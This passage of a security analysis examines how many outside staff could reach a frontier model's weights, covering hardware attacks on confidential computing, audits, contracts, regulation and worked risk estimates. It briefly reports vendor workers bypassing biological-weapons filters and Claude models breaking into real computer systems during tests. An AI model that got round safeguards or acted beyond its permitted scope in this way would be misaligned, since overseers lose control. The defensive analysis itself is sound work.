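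Recording the traffic would also be a poor way to copy weights directly. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one memory channel, on a type of server that uses at least sixteen. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary of encrypted values, which works when the data has few possible values. Weights have far too many, because the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. If each weight takes two bytes, a block holds eight weights and could have up to 2¹²⁸ different values.

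The more realistic danger is theft of the attestation key. That key is only a few dozen bytes long, so Anthropic's limit on outgoing data would not slow the theft. A thief who used it to get the key that decrypts the weights would still need the encrypted file, which a host's storage engineer may be able to copy. The thief would also have to move the file's several terabytes out of the data center or decrypt them on a machine inside it.

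This route could make the guards much less useful. If the key management system accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief could buy a server, attack it at home and use its key. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers check whether a machine is in a secure location, or accept only specific processors known to be in one. Several blockchain projects are adopting these checks. If an AI developer did the same, a thief would have to attack an approved server inside the data center.

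### Counting technicians

The attacks match different jobs at the companies that host a model or supply its hardware.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Outside staff who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | A technician and a host engineer working together, or one person who does both jobs |
| Battering RAM | Physical access and high privileges on the server | The same |
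| Root-secret attack on EPYC Milan | Extensive software control of the server | Host engineers |
| Fabricked | Control of the boot firmware | Host engineers who manage firmware, or the people who write it |
| GPUBreach | A program running on the same GPU | Few in particular, since any customer sharing the GPU could do it |
| AMI's MegaRAC flaw | A network connection to an unpatched BMC | Staff with access to the management network |

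An attack that requires two people with different jobs is much less likely to happen. Suppose a host has 100 technicians and 100 engineers, each with a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. If any of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the theft takes one of each, the chance that each group has someone willing is (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰)², or about 0.9%, and the two would still have to find each other. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a technician who needs an engineer's help shouldn't count the same as an engineer who can act alone.

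This separation offers little protection against a host's management, which can assign a technician and an engineer to the same task. The laboratory results therefore make Habryka's claim about a company's espionage team plausible, though they don't prove it, and they would give less support to a similar claim about a lone technician.

Technicians who can open the servers belong in a count of effective access, listed separately as people who would probably need help. This holds even if the servers use Intel or AMD confidential computing, because neither company offers protection against physical attack. The host's supervision and the developer's checks on which processors may receive the key are what keep these technicians from the weights. The case for including guards and electricians who can't open the racks is much weaker.

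## What contracts, audits and known incidents reveal about outside staff

A developer that wants to include its host's technicians and engineers in its weight-access count has to ask the host how many there are. On standard terms, it usually won't get a number. Amazon, Google and Microsoft promise cloud customers that they limit which staff can handle customers' data and require those staff to keep it confidential, but they don't list the staff.

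| What the developer wants to know | What a cloud customer on standard terms usually learns |
|---|---|
| Names | Nothing |
| Headcount | Nothing |
| Screening | That the host runs background checks where the law allows |
| Nationality | Nothing, unless the customer pays for a restricted service |
| Subcontractors | Names of companies that may handle personal data, with their locations and tasks |
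| Departures | Nothing about individuals |

Of these, a guarantee of staff nationality is the easiest to buy. Amazon says that only US citizens on US soil operate its GovCloud regions, which it built for US government work. A developer that kept its weights there would know every operator's nationality but not their names.

Cloud companies list their subcontractors because European data-protection law requires them to get customers' permission before passing personal data to anyone else. Microsoft's list includes firms that supply contract staff to work alongside its own employees. But a weights file may not count as personal data, and a landlord's electricians or a chip company's firmware engineers probably wouldn't be on such a list anyway.

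A frontier developer may get better terms than these. Anthropic plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, which should give it some bargaining power. Its contracts might include staffing rules that aren't public.

Even a cooperative host might not know offhand how many of its staff can reach the weights. It assigns engineers to services and buildings rather than customers, so an engineer on call for a storage service may look after thousands of customers' files. The host would have to identify the machines and services that hold the weights, list who can reach each one, and remove duplicates. This is tedious but feasible, because the host needs the same access lists for its own security.

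### What a SOC 2 audit covers

Most business customers rely on an auditor instead of asking about individual staff. For a SOC 2 report, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defines, an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise Type 2 reports, but customers normally have to agree to keep them confidential.

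Suppose a developer keeps all its weights on one company's cloud. Under the carve-out method, the developer describes what the cloud company does for it but leaves the cloud company's controls outside the audit. It also lists the controls it assumes the cloud company has, such as locking server rooms and promptly cancelling the badges of people who leave. The auditor tests how the developer supervises the cloud company, which may just mean checking that someone at the developer reads the cloud company's SOC 2 report every year.

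Under the inclusive method, the audit covers the cloud company's relevant controls. The cloud company's managers must vouch for those controls in writing, and the auditor tests them.

For example, the auditor might pick 25 of the developer's employees and check that each had approval to access the weights. The access checks would end there under the carve-out method, but under the inclusive method the auditor might also pick 25 of the cloud company's technicians and check that each still had a reason to enter the server rooms. The developer could therefore get a clean carve-out report even if the cloud company had given a badge to everyone who asked.

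Companies that rent from a big cloud nearly always use the carve-out method, because a cloud company with so many customers can't let each one's auditor inspect it. The cloud company's own report can fill part of the gap, but it covers general controls and probably not the particular accelerators that run one customer's model. The cloud company may also have carved out the landlord of a leased building. For a developer with as many hosts as Anthropic, a reader would have to collect many reports that cover different periods and services.

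Neither method normally produces a published headcount. But an auditor needs a complete list of technicians to choose 25 of them fairly, so the audit files probably include the total. The auditor could report it with little extra work if the host agreed.

A clean audit is also weak evidence about any one person. If 1,000 people had badges for the server rooms, and ten of them should have lost theirs when they changed jobs, an auditor who checked 25 badges at random would have about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of missing all ten. Auditors use samples to check whether a process generally works, but a dishonest technician with a valid badge would pass every test.

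### Logs and approvals that customers can see

Google and Microsoft also let customers see some of what their staff do. With Google's Access Transparency, a customer gets a log entry when a Google employee looks at content the customer has stored in a supported service. The entry gives the time, the data involved, what the employee did, the reason (a support ticket, for instance) and the country where the employee works, but not the employee's name. With Access Approval, the employee also needs the customer's approval first.

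Google leaves several kinds of access out of these logs. It doesn't log automated jobs that process customers' files, so an engineer who writes the code for such a job won't appear in them. It also leaves out queries that aren't aimed at a particular customer's content, and cases where the law forbids Google from telling the customer. If the customer has given a Google employee permission directly, that employee's actions go into a different log.

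A technician who pulls out a disk or an engineer who signs an accelerator's firmware probably wouldn't appear in the log, because neither opens the customer's files through Google's software.

Even a perfect log would record only the times someone looked at the data, while a weight-access count includes everyone who could have looked. If a developer sees three entries in a year, it knows that someone at Google looked at its data three times, even though three hundred engineers might have been able to.

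Google's Access Approval could make its staff a little easier to count. If Google's engineers can read the weights only after the developer agrees, the developer is authorizing their access and can include them in its own records. But the developer still wouldn't know whether two approved requests came from the same engineer or from two different ones.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure resembles Access Approval. When a Microsoft engineer needs to see a customer's data, usually to solve a support problem, the customer can approve or reject the request, which expires after four days without an answer. Microsoft lists three situations in which its staff don't have to ask: an emergency, such as a major outage; a legal demand from a government; and accidental exposure, as when a network engineer records traffic to find a fault and captures some customer data.

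The emergency exception matters most for weights, because an engineer repairing a broken service may need broad privileges quickly. Microsoft says such emergencies are rare and mostly don't involve customer data.

If Amazon's Nitro servers really have no login for operators, that protects customers better than a log of operator access would, but it gives them less to inspect.

All these tools run on the host's own systems. They should deter an engineer who is curious or has taken a bribe, but executives who ordered a theft, as in Habryka's scenario, could perhaps have someone bypass them.

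### A federal rule on other companies' staff

US federal agencies have a rule for outside providers' staff. It is control PS-7, on "external personnel", in SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog of security controls. An organization that follows PS-7 must set and document security requirements for these staff, require the providers to comply, and monitor whether they do. Providers must also tell the organization when anyone who has its credentials or badges, or privileges on its systems, leaves or changes jobs. The organization sets the deadline for this notice.

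A private AI developer doesn't have to follow PS-7 but could write it into a contract. A site reliability engineer with privileges on servers that run the developer's model would arguably be covered. A technician with only the cloud company's badge might not be, since the developer didn't issue the badge and the technician may have no account.

PS-7 also doesn't require a headcount. The developer would hear about departures but not necessarily about new arrivals, so it would need an initial list and a notice for each new person to keep a running total. With those two additions, PS-7 would be nearly sufficient for counting outside staff.

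In practice, an agency that uses a large cloud company relies on a government-approved assessment of the company's controls, much as a private customer relies on SOC 2, rather than managing the company's engineers individually. The Defense Department's experience with Microsoft, described below, shows how much such an assessment can miss.

### What California and the EU require

California was the first US state to regulate how frontier developers protect their weights. Its SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

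This wording avoids the argument over who is an insider, since a cloud technician has to be either internal or external. But California requires the developer only to describe its approach, not to give the number of people with access or say whether it has included its hosts' staff. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security if it explains the type of redaction and the reason.

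Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its protection of weights, has legal force and is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If a large developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, like the one Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking, would therefore be riskier to make in the compliance framework than in the voluntary policy.

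SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This could apply to a count of the people with access to model weights. If a developer knew that engineers at its hosting companies could also obtain the weights, the statement "only 40 people can obtain our weights" would be harder to defend than "40 of our employees have authorized access".

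The law would do less to reveal a theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but theft of weights or unauthorized access to them counts only if it results in death or injury. If a host's engineer sold a copy of a model to a competitor that used it secretly, the developer might not have to report the theft.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections restrict what AI developers may do to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-center technician who saw a colleague attach a strange device to a server would probably not qualify, although any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to the state.

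The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing effective access. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission released it in July 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the code requires adequate protection for both models and the physical infrastructure they run on. When a developer rents its machines, other companies own much of that infrastructure.

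Each developer sets its own "Security Goal", which determines how strong the protection must be, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI. The goal has to address insiders, but the code doesn't make clear whether a host's staff are insiders.

An appendix on security more specifically recommends that developers authorize only the people and software that need access to the weights, audit that access at least every six months, and limit data-center entry to people who need it. Developers should also run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or "might reasonably obtain" it. The last phrase describes effective access well, since a cloud company's host engineer might reasonably obtain the weights on an ordinary server. It is debatable, though, whether the engineer is the developer's "contractor" or just works for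 a company that is.

A developer could easily read the appendix more narrowly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, includes encryption of the weights, measures against insiders and limits on "unmonitored internal access". A developer that copied the word "internal" could meet its own framework without considering its hosts' staff. METR also notes that the security requirement applies only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model, since stealing a weaker one would be pointless.

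The code doesn't require a headcount either. The records that developers must keep for the EU's AI Office include a model's architecture and safety tests but not a list of people who can reach the weights (European Commission, 2025). Still, a developer that audits access twice a year will know how many people it has authorized. The AI Office can request information under the AI Act, so it could ask for that number and an estimate for the hosts' staff.

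The EU's rule on theft is stricter than California's. A developer that follows the code must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of its model's involvement, even if no one has been hurt. The report goes to the AI Office, so the public might not hear of it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all signed the code as developers of their own models, so Amazon's signature doesn't make it responsible under the code for Claude's weights. Anthropic, which has also signed, would have to pass the code's requirements on to Amazon by contract.

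In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing weights or customer data. It didn't give the number before or after the reduction, or specify whether any of the accounts belonged to its hosts' engineers. Neither California nor the EU would have required more detail. Because automated accounts can also have access, a list of people with access may miss someone who controls one of those accounts.

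### The Google engineer and the digital escorts

In July 2010, Google fired a site reliability engineer for looking at users' private accounts. Gawker, which broke the story that September, reported that the engineer had spied on at least four teenagers and looked up one boy's call records. The engineer had access through the job, because someone has to be able to repair the systems that hold the accounts.

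Google acted after people reported the engineer, according to Gawker. The company then said it was greatly increasing the time it spent checking its logs, which suggests that earlier checks could have caught the misuse. The users had no log of their own to check, and Google didn't offer cloud customers such a log, called Access Transparency, until 2018.

This case is old, and the engineer read personal messages and call records, which are tiny compared with a model's weights. Google has since put many more restrictions on its engineers. But the case shows that a host's trusted engineer can misuse ordinary working access, so it is hard to argue that these people should be left out of every count.

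Microsoft's "digital escorts" are more relevant to the question of whom to count. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department's rules restricted who could handle its sensitive data, so the engineers didn't log in themselves. They sent instructions to escorts in the United States, who had security clearances and typed in the commands.

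Many of the escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to be malicious, but said they "really can't tell". A team of about 50 escorts at one contractor handled hundreds of requests a month.

A count of people with authorized access would include the escorts but omit the engineers, who had most of the effective access. An engineer could write a script that copied data, and an escort might run it without understanding what it did. The escort had permission but perhaps lacked the knowledge to steal anything useful alone. An accurate count should include both, with a note that the engineer depended on the escort.

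The Defense Department is among the most demanding cloud customers, yet it seems to have known little about the arrangement. Former officials told ProPublica that they hadn't known about it. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft submitted to the department in 2025 mentioned escorted access but not that any of the escorted workers were foreign or in China. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort process to the government, and soon after the first article it stopped using China-based engineers for this work. The department ordered a review.

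The reporting showed that a customer can have clearance rules, a security plan and official assessments without knowing who is really giving the commands. An AI developer with an ordinary commercial contract would probably know even less, unless it had asked. The reporting didn't show that any of the engineers had stolen data.

### Anthropic's data-labeling vendors

Anthropic had a similar problem with the roughly 50,000 vendor workers whose conversations with Claude bypassed its biological-weapons filters. Their case is a good test of how well a frontier developer knows the people its suppliers employ, although these workers don't maintain servers or handle weights.

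Many of Anthropic's vendors had no screening that could stop even the less advanced would-be weapon makers the company worries about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in a footnote to its August 2026 Risk Report that, before April, such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. The February report hadn't treated the vendors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

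A few of the vendors' contractors also exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an unauthorized API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the unauthorized access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

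Before the tip, a list of people authorized to use Mythos Preview would have left out these contractors, who could use it anyway. Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't found their access. Unauthorized access to weights could also go unnoticed, although a thief would need far more than an API key, which only lets its holder query the model.

Anthropic could search for misuse of the filter gap only because it had kept the conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff read the remaining 62. A developer that suspected a cloud engineer of copying its weights might have no comparable records to search. The best records would be on the cloud provider's systems, and the provider might not have kept any.

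Anthropic concluded that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. That conclusion is sensible, and it applies at least as strongly to staff Anthropic neither hires nor manages.

Anthropic has shown that it can make demands of outside companies. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests in a third party's badly configured environment. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them only with required practices in place. Pausing work with a cloud company that has a multibillion-dollar contract is harder than pausing work with a testing firm, but a developer could ask for staffing information before it sends the weights to a new host.

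### The June 2026 directive

For a few weeks in 2026, the nationality of people with access to a frontier model was a legal issue. On June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the order to national security and a dispute over a possible jailbreak.

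Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers, foreign or not. RUSI says it did so because complying any other way would have been difficult. Anthropic knows which companies buy Claude but presumably not the citizenship of everyone who uses it there. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) dates the shutdown to the day of the order.

Some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

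The restrictions eased in stages. By June 27, the government had agreed to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" US companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). By September, Anthropic was again offering Fable 5, along with the newer Fable 5.1, to business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its cloud partners for a new service that would support these models.

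Whether the order reached those companies' engineers depends on what "access" meant. The phrase "any foreign national" is broad enough to include a Canadian engineer at Amazon who maintains servers that hold Fable 5, but the only workers the order names are Anthropic's own. Much of the dispute seems to have been about what people could get the model to do, which suggests Lutnick took "access" mainly to mean using the model.

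Ordinary US export rules also point to a narrower reading. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that the foreigner has to actually see the technology, not just be theoretically able to. By that standard, an engineer who could read the weights but never did would not have received them. The June directive was a special order, though, and may have been meant to set a stricter test.

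Anthropic's response also fits the narrower reading. Turning off a model stops customers from sending it questions, but it doesn't remove the weights from a cloud company's disks or change who maintains the servers. To apply the order to host staff, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights from its hosts' machines or get each host to keep its foreign engineers off those machines. Neither step appears in the public accounts of the shutdown.

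If a future order clearly covered the hosts, a developer would need to know within hours the nationality of people it doesn't employ. Standard contracts wouldn't provide this information. A developer that already kept a count by host, job and nationality could respond much more precisely than by shutting everything down.

### Whether outside staff have stolen weights

No public case shows a cloud engineer, data-center technician or hardware vendor's employee stealing a frontier model's weights. Two other cases come fairly close.

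In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with stealing files about the company's AI data centers, including its TPU systems. A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted text from internal documents into a notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned the engineer's badge at a Google building while the engineer was in China. The uploads began in 2022, and Google didn't discover them until late 2023.

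The engineer took documents, not weights, and a few pages of text are much easier to smuggle out than a file of several terabytes. But the engineer worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers, and Google hosts other developers' models. Google was the victim in this case, though someone in a similar job could target one of those developers.

The other case involved leaked weights but no hosting company. In January 2024, someone anonymously posted a model online that turned out to belong to the French developer Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked an old version that Mistral had given the customer. A count limited to Mistral's own staff would have missed this person.

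The lack of a known theft by outside staff is some evidence that such thefts are uncommon, especially thefts by people who want to publish the weights, since a leaked frontier model would quickly attract attention. It is much weaker evidence that theft by spies is uncommon, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, a spy has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may depend on the spy's employer to detect the theft.

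## Four ways to count outside staff, with a worked example

A developer that wants to publish how many people have access to its model weights has no official rule to follow. NIST released a draft on AI data-center security for comment in July 2026, but *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) leaves the supply chain and operations staff to a separate project. The developer could count only its own employees, everyone with authorized access, or everyone with effective access. It could also publish a separate figure for each group.

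The four ways of counting can give very different totals, as this invented example shows. A developer runs one model on servers it rents from a cloud company. No one belongs to more than one of the groups below.

| Group (invented figures) | People | Employees only | Authorized access | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer employees with authorized access | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cloud staff with authorized access | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
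| Other host engineers | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Data-center technicians | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Firmware engineers at hardware vendors | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 645 | 60 | 75 | 645 |

The last column assumes that every group can reach the weights. If confidential computing blocks access for the 40 host engineers, the total falls to 605.

### Developer employees only

The developer can vouch for the 60 because it hired them and can cancel their access today. An auditor can check the number against the developer's account records. The figure also helps track a company over time. If it falls from 60 to 40, the developer has probably cut some permissions.

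But the developer might instead have moved 20 of the 60 to a contractor. The count would then fall by a third even though nobody had lost access. A count of employees can also mislead when nobody is trying to manipulate it, since companies usually have other reasons for using suppliers. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published by The Information, reports that Anthropic scrambled to sign deals with SpaceX, Google and others because of unexpected demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork. Those deals would not have raised a count of Anthropic's employees, however many people the suppliers assigned to the work.

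It is also a poor way to compare companies. A developer that owned its cloud would employ the 15 authorized cloud staff and report 75 people, while the developer in the example reports 60 for the same workforce.

A company that follows this rule isn't being dishonest if it labels the figure clearly, since "60 of our employees have authorized access" is true and doesn't cover anyone else. But the figure doesn't help a reader who wants to know how likely the weights are to leak.

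### Everyone with authorized access

Counting permissions instead of employment contracts gives 75, and moving 20 people to a contractor no longer changes the result. This method is close to how security experts set limits. In its 2024 benchmark for SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

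Permission to use the weights on a restricted system is very different from permission to copy them. RAND suggests that a researcher on the restricted system might get a monthly output quota of one gigabyte. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the file or less, because compressed or partial weights may still work well, but even a tenth would take more than eight years. Someone with permission to copy the weights might need only an afternoon. A total of 75 could describe either kind of access, so the developer should say how many of the 75 can make a copy.

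Karnofsky similarly said in the comments on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that people can have authorized access to something and still be unable to take it away.

More seriously, the 40 host engineers don't appear at all, although they could read the weights on an ordinary server without anyone's permission. RAND's limits probably omit such people too. Its SL3 benchmark allows a developer to keep weights with a cloud provider but specifies that "no third-party service has access to the weights", so RAND apparently doesn't regard hosting as access.

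This rule can penalize good security. Suppose the developer starts requiring its own approval before any host engineer can see its data, as Google's Access Approval allows. If all 40 engineers eventually get an approval, the count rises from 75 to 115, although the developer has more control than before.

Technical defenses are meant to stop people without permission, so a developer that publishes good evidence about its hosts' defenses could describe those defenses instead of counting the people. Karnofsky guessed, though he wasn't confident, that people who can log in to the same machines but lack authorization would find it quite difficult to extract the weights. Without good published evidence about the defenses, a reader can't tell whether it is safe to ignore the 40.

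### Everyone with effective access

Effective access is the closest of these measures to the danger, because a thief needs a practical way to get the weights, with or without permission. Governments already use similar tests to decide whom to screen. CanadaBuys' *ITSM Security Classification Guide* (2019), part of a Canadian government contract for an IT system, requires a Secret clearance for contractors and subcontractors "with a job function or role that may permit access" to the system's data. The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach to background checks.

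However, the total depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. On an ordinary server, a host engineer may be able to steal the weights alone, while technicians and firmware engineers usually need help. The invented case therefore has at least four defensible answers, even if all 75 authorized people could act alone:

| | Including people who would need help | Only people who could act alone |
|---|---|---|
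| Ordinary servers | 645 | 115 |
| Confidential computing that shuts out host engineers | 605 | 75 |

Even the count of 605 is questionable, because a host engineer who can't read the memory might still be the accomplice a technician needs. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers needed both physical access and control of the operating system to break Intel's protection. If the count includes people who need help, it should exclude the 40 engineers only when the design also prevents them from giving that help.

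A developer would be tempted to choose the assumptions that give the lowest number. The total also looks more exact than it is. If the cloud company knows only that it has between 300 and 800 technicians with access to the right rooms, the total for ordinary servers is between 445 and 945.

The best way to defend this rule is to publish the assumptions with the total and to count by job. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, would have an organization assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Outside developers who work on critical components would get a level too. Only people at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. A vendor's repair technician at a lower level would need a constant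 escort, and the organization would log everything the technician did.

A developer that had done this would already know which jobs to include. But the ranking was meant for organizations trying to withstand the most capable states, and most hosts probably have nothing like it.

### Separate figures for each group

The developer could also publish the five figures from the example (60, 15, 40, 500 and 30) with a sentence about what each group can do. Readers could then add up the first two if they care only about authorized access, or add the host engineers back if they doubt that confidential computing works.

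Separate figures keep a large group from hiding a small, dangerous one. The 30 firmware engineers are less than 5% of the 645, but their code may run on every server that holds the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* calls the systems that manage firmware and coordinate servers a "blast radius multiplier" because a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster. A developer could revoke technicians' badges to lower its total by 100 and still have the same 30 people writing firmware.

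Developers also become easier to compare. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, according to Constantin. A count by job would have moved the data center's technicians from xAI's technician count to Anthropic's when Anthropic's weights replaced xAI's on the servers, regardless of who employed them. Listing the employer as well shows which company has to fix a problem. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that NIST's draft treats operators, tenants and model owners as jointly responsible for security in shared data centers.

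Where a headcount is unknown, the developer can give a range or the number of sites. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a cloud startup about a week old (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). A host that new may not have hired most of its technicians yet. An entry such as "One new host, two sites, staffing not yet known" would be more informative than a guess or an omission. The number of sites is a crude measure, since one building might have 20 technicians and another 200, but each additional site adds doors to guard and people to vet.

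The main objection is that the breakdown would help attackers choose whom to recruit. RAND warns that a recruiter can hide whom they work for and invent a story that suits the target's beliefs. An engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive might hand over data to someone posing as a transparency campaigner. Habryka pressed Anthropic for details but acknowledged that it can be hard to provide verifiable information without helping attackers.

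The developer can remove most of this risk by rounding the numbers, leaving out job titles and building names, and showing the exact figures only to an auditor. A spy agency already knows that hardware vendors employ firmware engineers, and learning that there are between 20 and 50 of them doesn't reveal who they are. The objection is stronger for very small groups. If only two people hold a signing key, the developer should probably count them as part of a larger category in the public figures.

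Separate figures would also take more work and require the hosts' cooperation. Some readers would add up the numbers and report that 645 people can steal the model, so the developer should explain prominently why the groups aren't equally dangerous.

### Headcount and risk

Suppose each person in the invented case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The expected number of thefts by a group that year is the number of people in it, times the chance that each one tries, times the chance that an attempt succeeds.

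If authorized employees succeed half the time, the 60 of them account for 60 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.003 thefts a year, or about one every 333 years. If technicians succeed only 1% of the time, because they usually need an accomplice and special equipment, the 500 of them account for 500 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.0005 thefts a year, or one every 2,000 years. There are more than eight times as many technicians as authorized employees, but they add one-sixth as much risk.

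The result depends heavily on the technicians' success rate. If they succeed 10% of the time, their expected thefts rise to 0.005 a year, two-thirds more than the employees'. The two groups' expected thefts are equal at a 6% success rate. Nobody has published a measured rate for technicians in a guarded data center, and the laboratory attacks don't provide one, so it's uncertain whether the true rate is above or below 6%.

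Adding invented success rates for the other groups shows how little the total headcount reveals:

| Group | People | Success rate | Expected thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized developer employees | 60 | 50% | 0.003 |
| Authorized cloud staff | 15 | 50% | 0.00075 |
| Other host engineers | 40 | 50% | 0.002 |
| Technicians | 500 | 1% | 0.0005 |
| Firmware engineers | 30 | 5% | 0.00015 |
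| Total | 645 | | 0.0064 |

The 40 host engineers are 6% of the people but account for 31% of expected thefts. If confidential computing stops them completely, the headcount falls from 645 to 605 and expected thefts fall to 0.0044 a year. Removing 40 technicians instead would lower the headcount by the same amount but reduce expected thefts by less than 1%.

The assumption that everyone is equally likely to try is also doubtful. An intelligence service that wants the weights will probably approach people who can deliver them, which would make authorized employees and host engineers more likely to try. But a developer may vet its own staff much more carefully than a contractor vets technicians. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights.

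The calculation also treats each theft as one person's decision. The five groups leave out the cloud company's executives because they don't normally repair servers or have accounts on them. But an executive could order an engineer and a technician to work together and tell the guards not to interfere. If this raised the success rate to 50% and the executive were as unlikely to try as everyone else, the executive would add only 0.00005 expected thefts a year, one-sixtieth of the employees' figure. With a 0.6% yearly chance of trying, the executive would add as much risk as all 60 employees.

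Estimates of the real chance differ widely. With a 50% success rate, Habryka's guess of 6% for the three big cloud companies together would mean 0.03 thefts a year, ten times the employees' figure. Hodak's near-zero estimate for Microsoft would mean almost none. Hiring 500 more technicians would double the technicians' contribution but leave the executive's roughly the same, because the executive needs only a few of them.

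### A disclosure that an auditor could check

The invented developer could publish the following six lines. The right-hand column lists what an auditor would need to see.

| Disclosure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| On September 30, 60 of our employees had authorized access to the model's weights. Twelve of them could make a full copy. | A dated list from the developer's account system, the approval for each person, and a test of what their permissions allow |
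| Fifteen employees of our cloud company also had authorized access. None could make a full copy. | The same records, plus the cloud company's confirmation that it employs these people |
| Another 40 of the cloud company's engineers could control servers that decrypt the weights. These servers do not use confidential computing. | The cloud company's list of administrator accounts for those servers, including emergency and automated accounts and who controls them |
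| Between 400 and 600 technicians, at six sites, could open those servers. Most would need help to obtain the weights. | Badge and cabinet-key records for each site, including contractors, with duplicates removed, and the reasoning behind "most would need help" |
| Between 20 and 50 engineers at hardware vendors could change or sign the servers' firmware. | Each vendor's list of people who can edit or sign the code, and its review rules |
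| These figures exclude guards, electricians and executives. They also exclude one new host with two sites, which has not yet given us its numbers. | A list of every host and site that holds the weights, and the developer's requests to the new host |

The developer's own staff should be the easiest to check. The firmware engineers would probably be the hardest, because the vendor may have no contract with the developer. But there is a precedent for asking suppliers about their staff. NIST's control on screening outside developers, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft, involves the supplier giving the customer a list of everyone authorized to work on a component. Thiergart and colleagues would also have main suppliers pass their security requirements on to subcontractors. The developer could ask its cloud company to put both terms in its contracts with hardware vendors.

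An auditor would do better to find every copy of the weights and then check who can reach each one, because checking only the names on these lists could miss a copy in another building. RAND's SL3 benchmark would make this easier, because it requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy, such as one for a new data center. The auditor could compare those approvals with the storage records and the list of sites. If a copy were in a building missing from that list, the disclosure would be incomplete, even if all 60 employees' permissions were in order.

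The auditor should also test any claim that lowers the count. If the developer later moves the model to confidential computing and takes the 40 host engineers off the list, the auditor could have one of them load an altered program and check that the key management system does not send the key. That would test only one route to the weights, so the auditor would also need to look for unencrypted backups and check whether those engineers could still help a technician who has opened the server.
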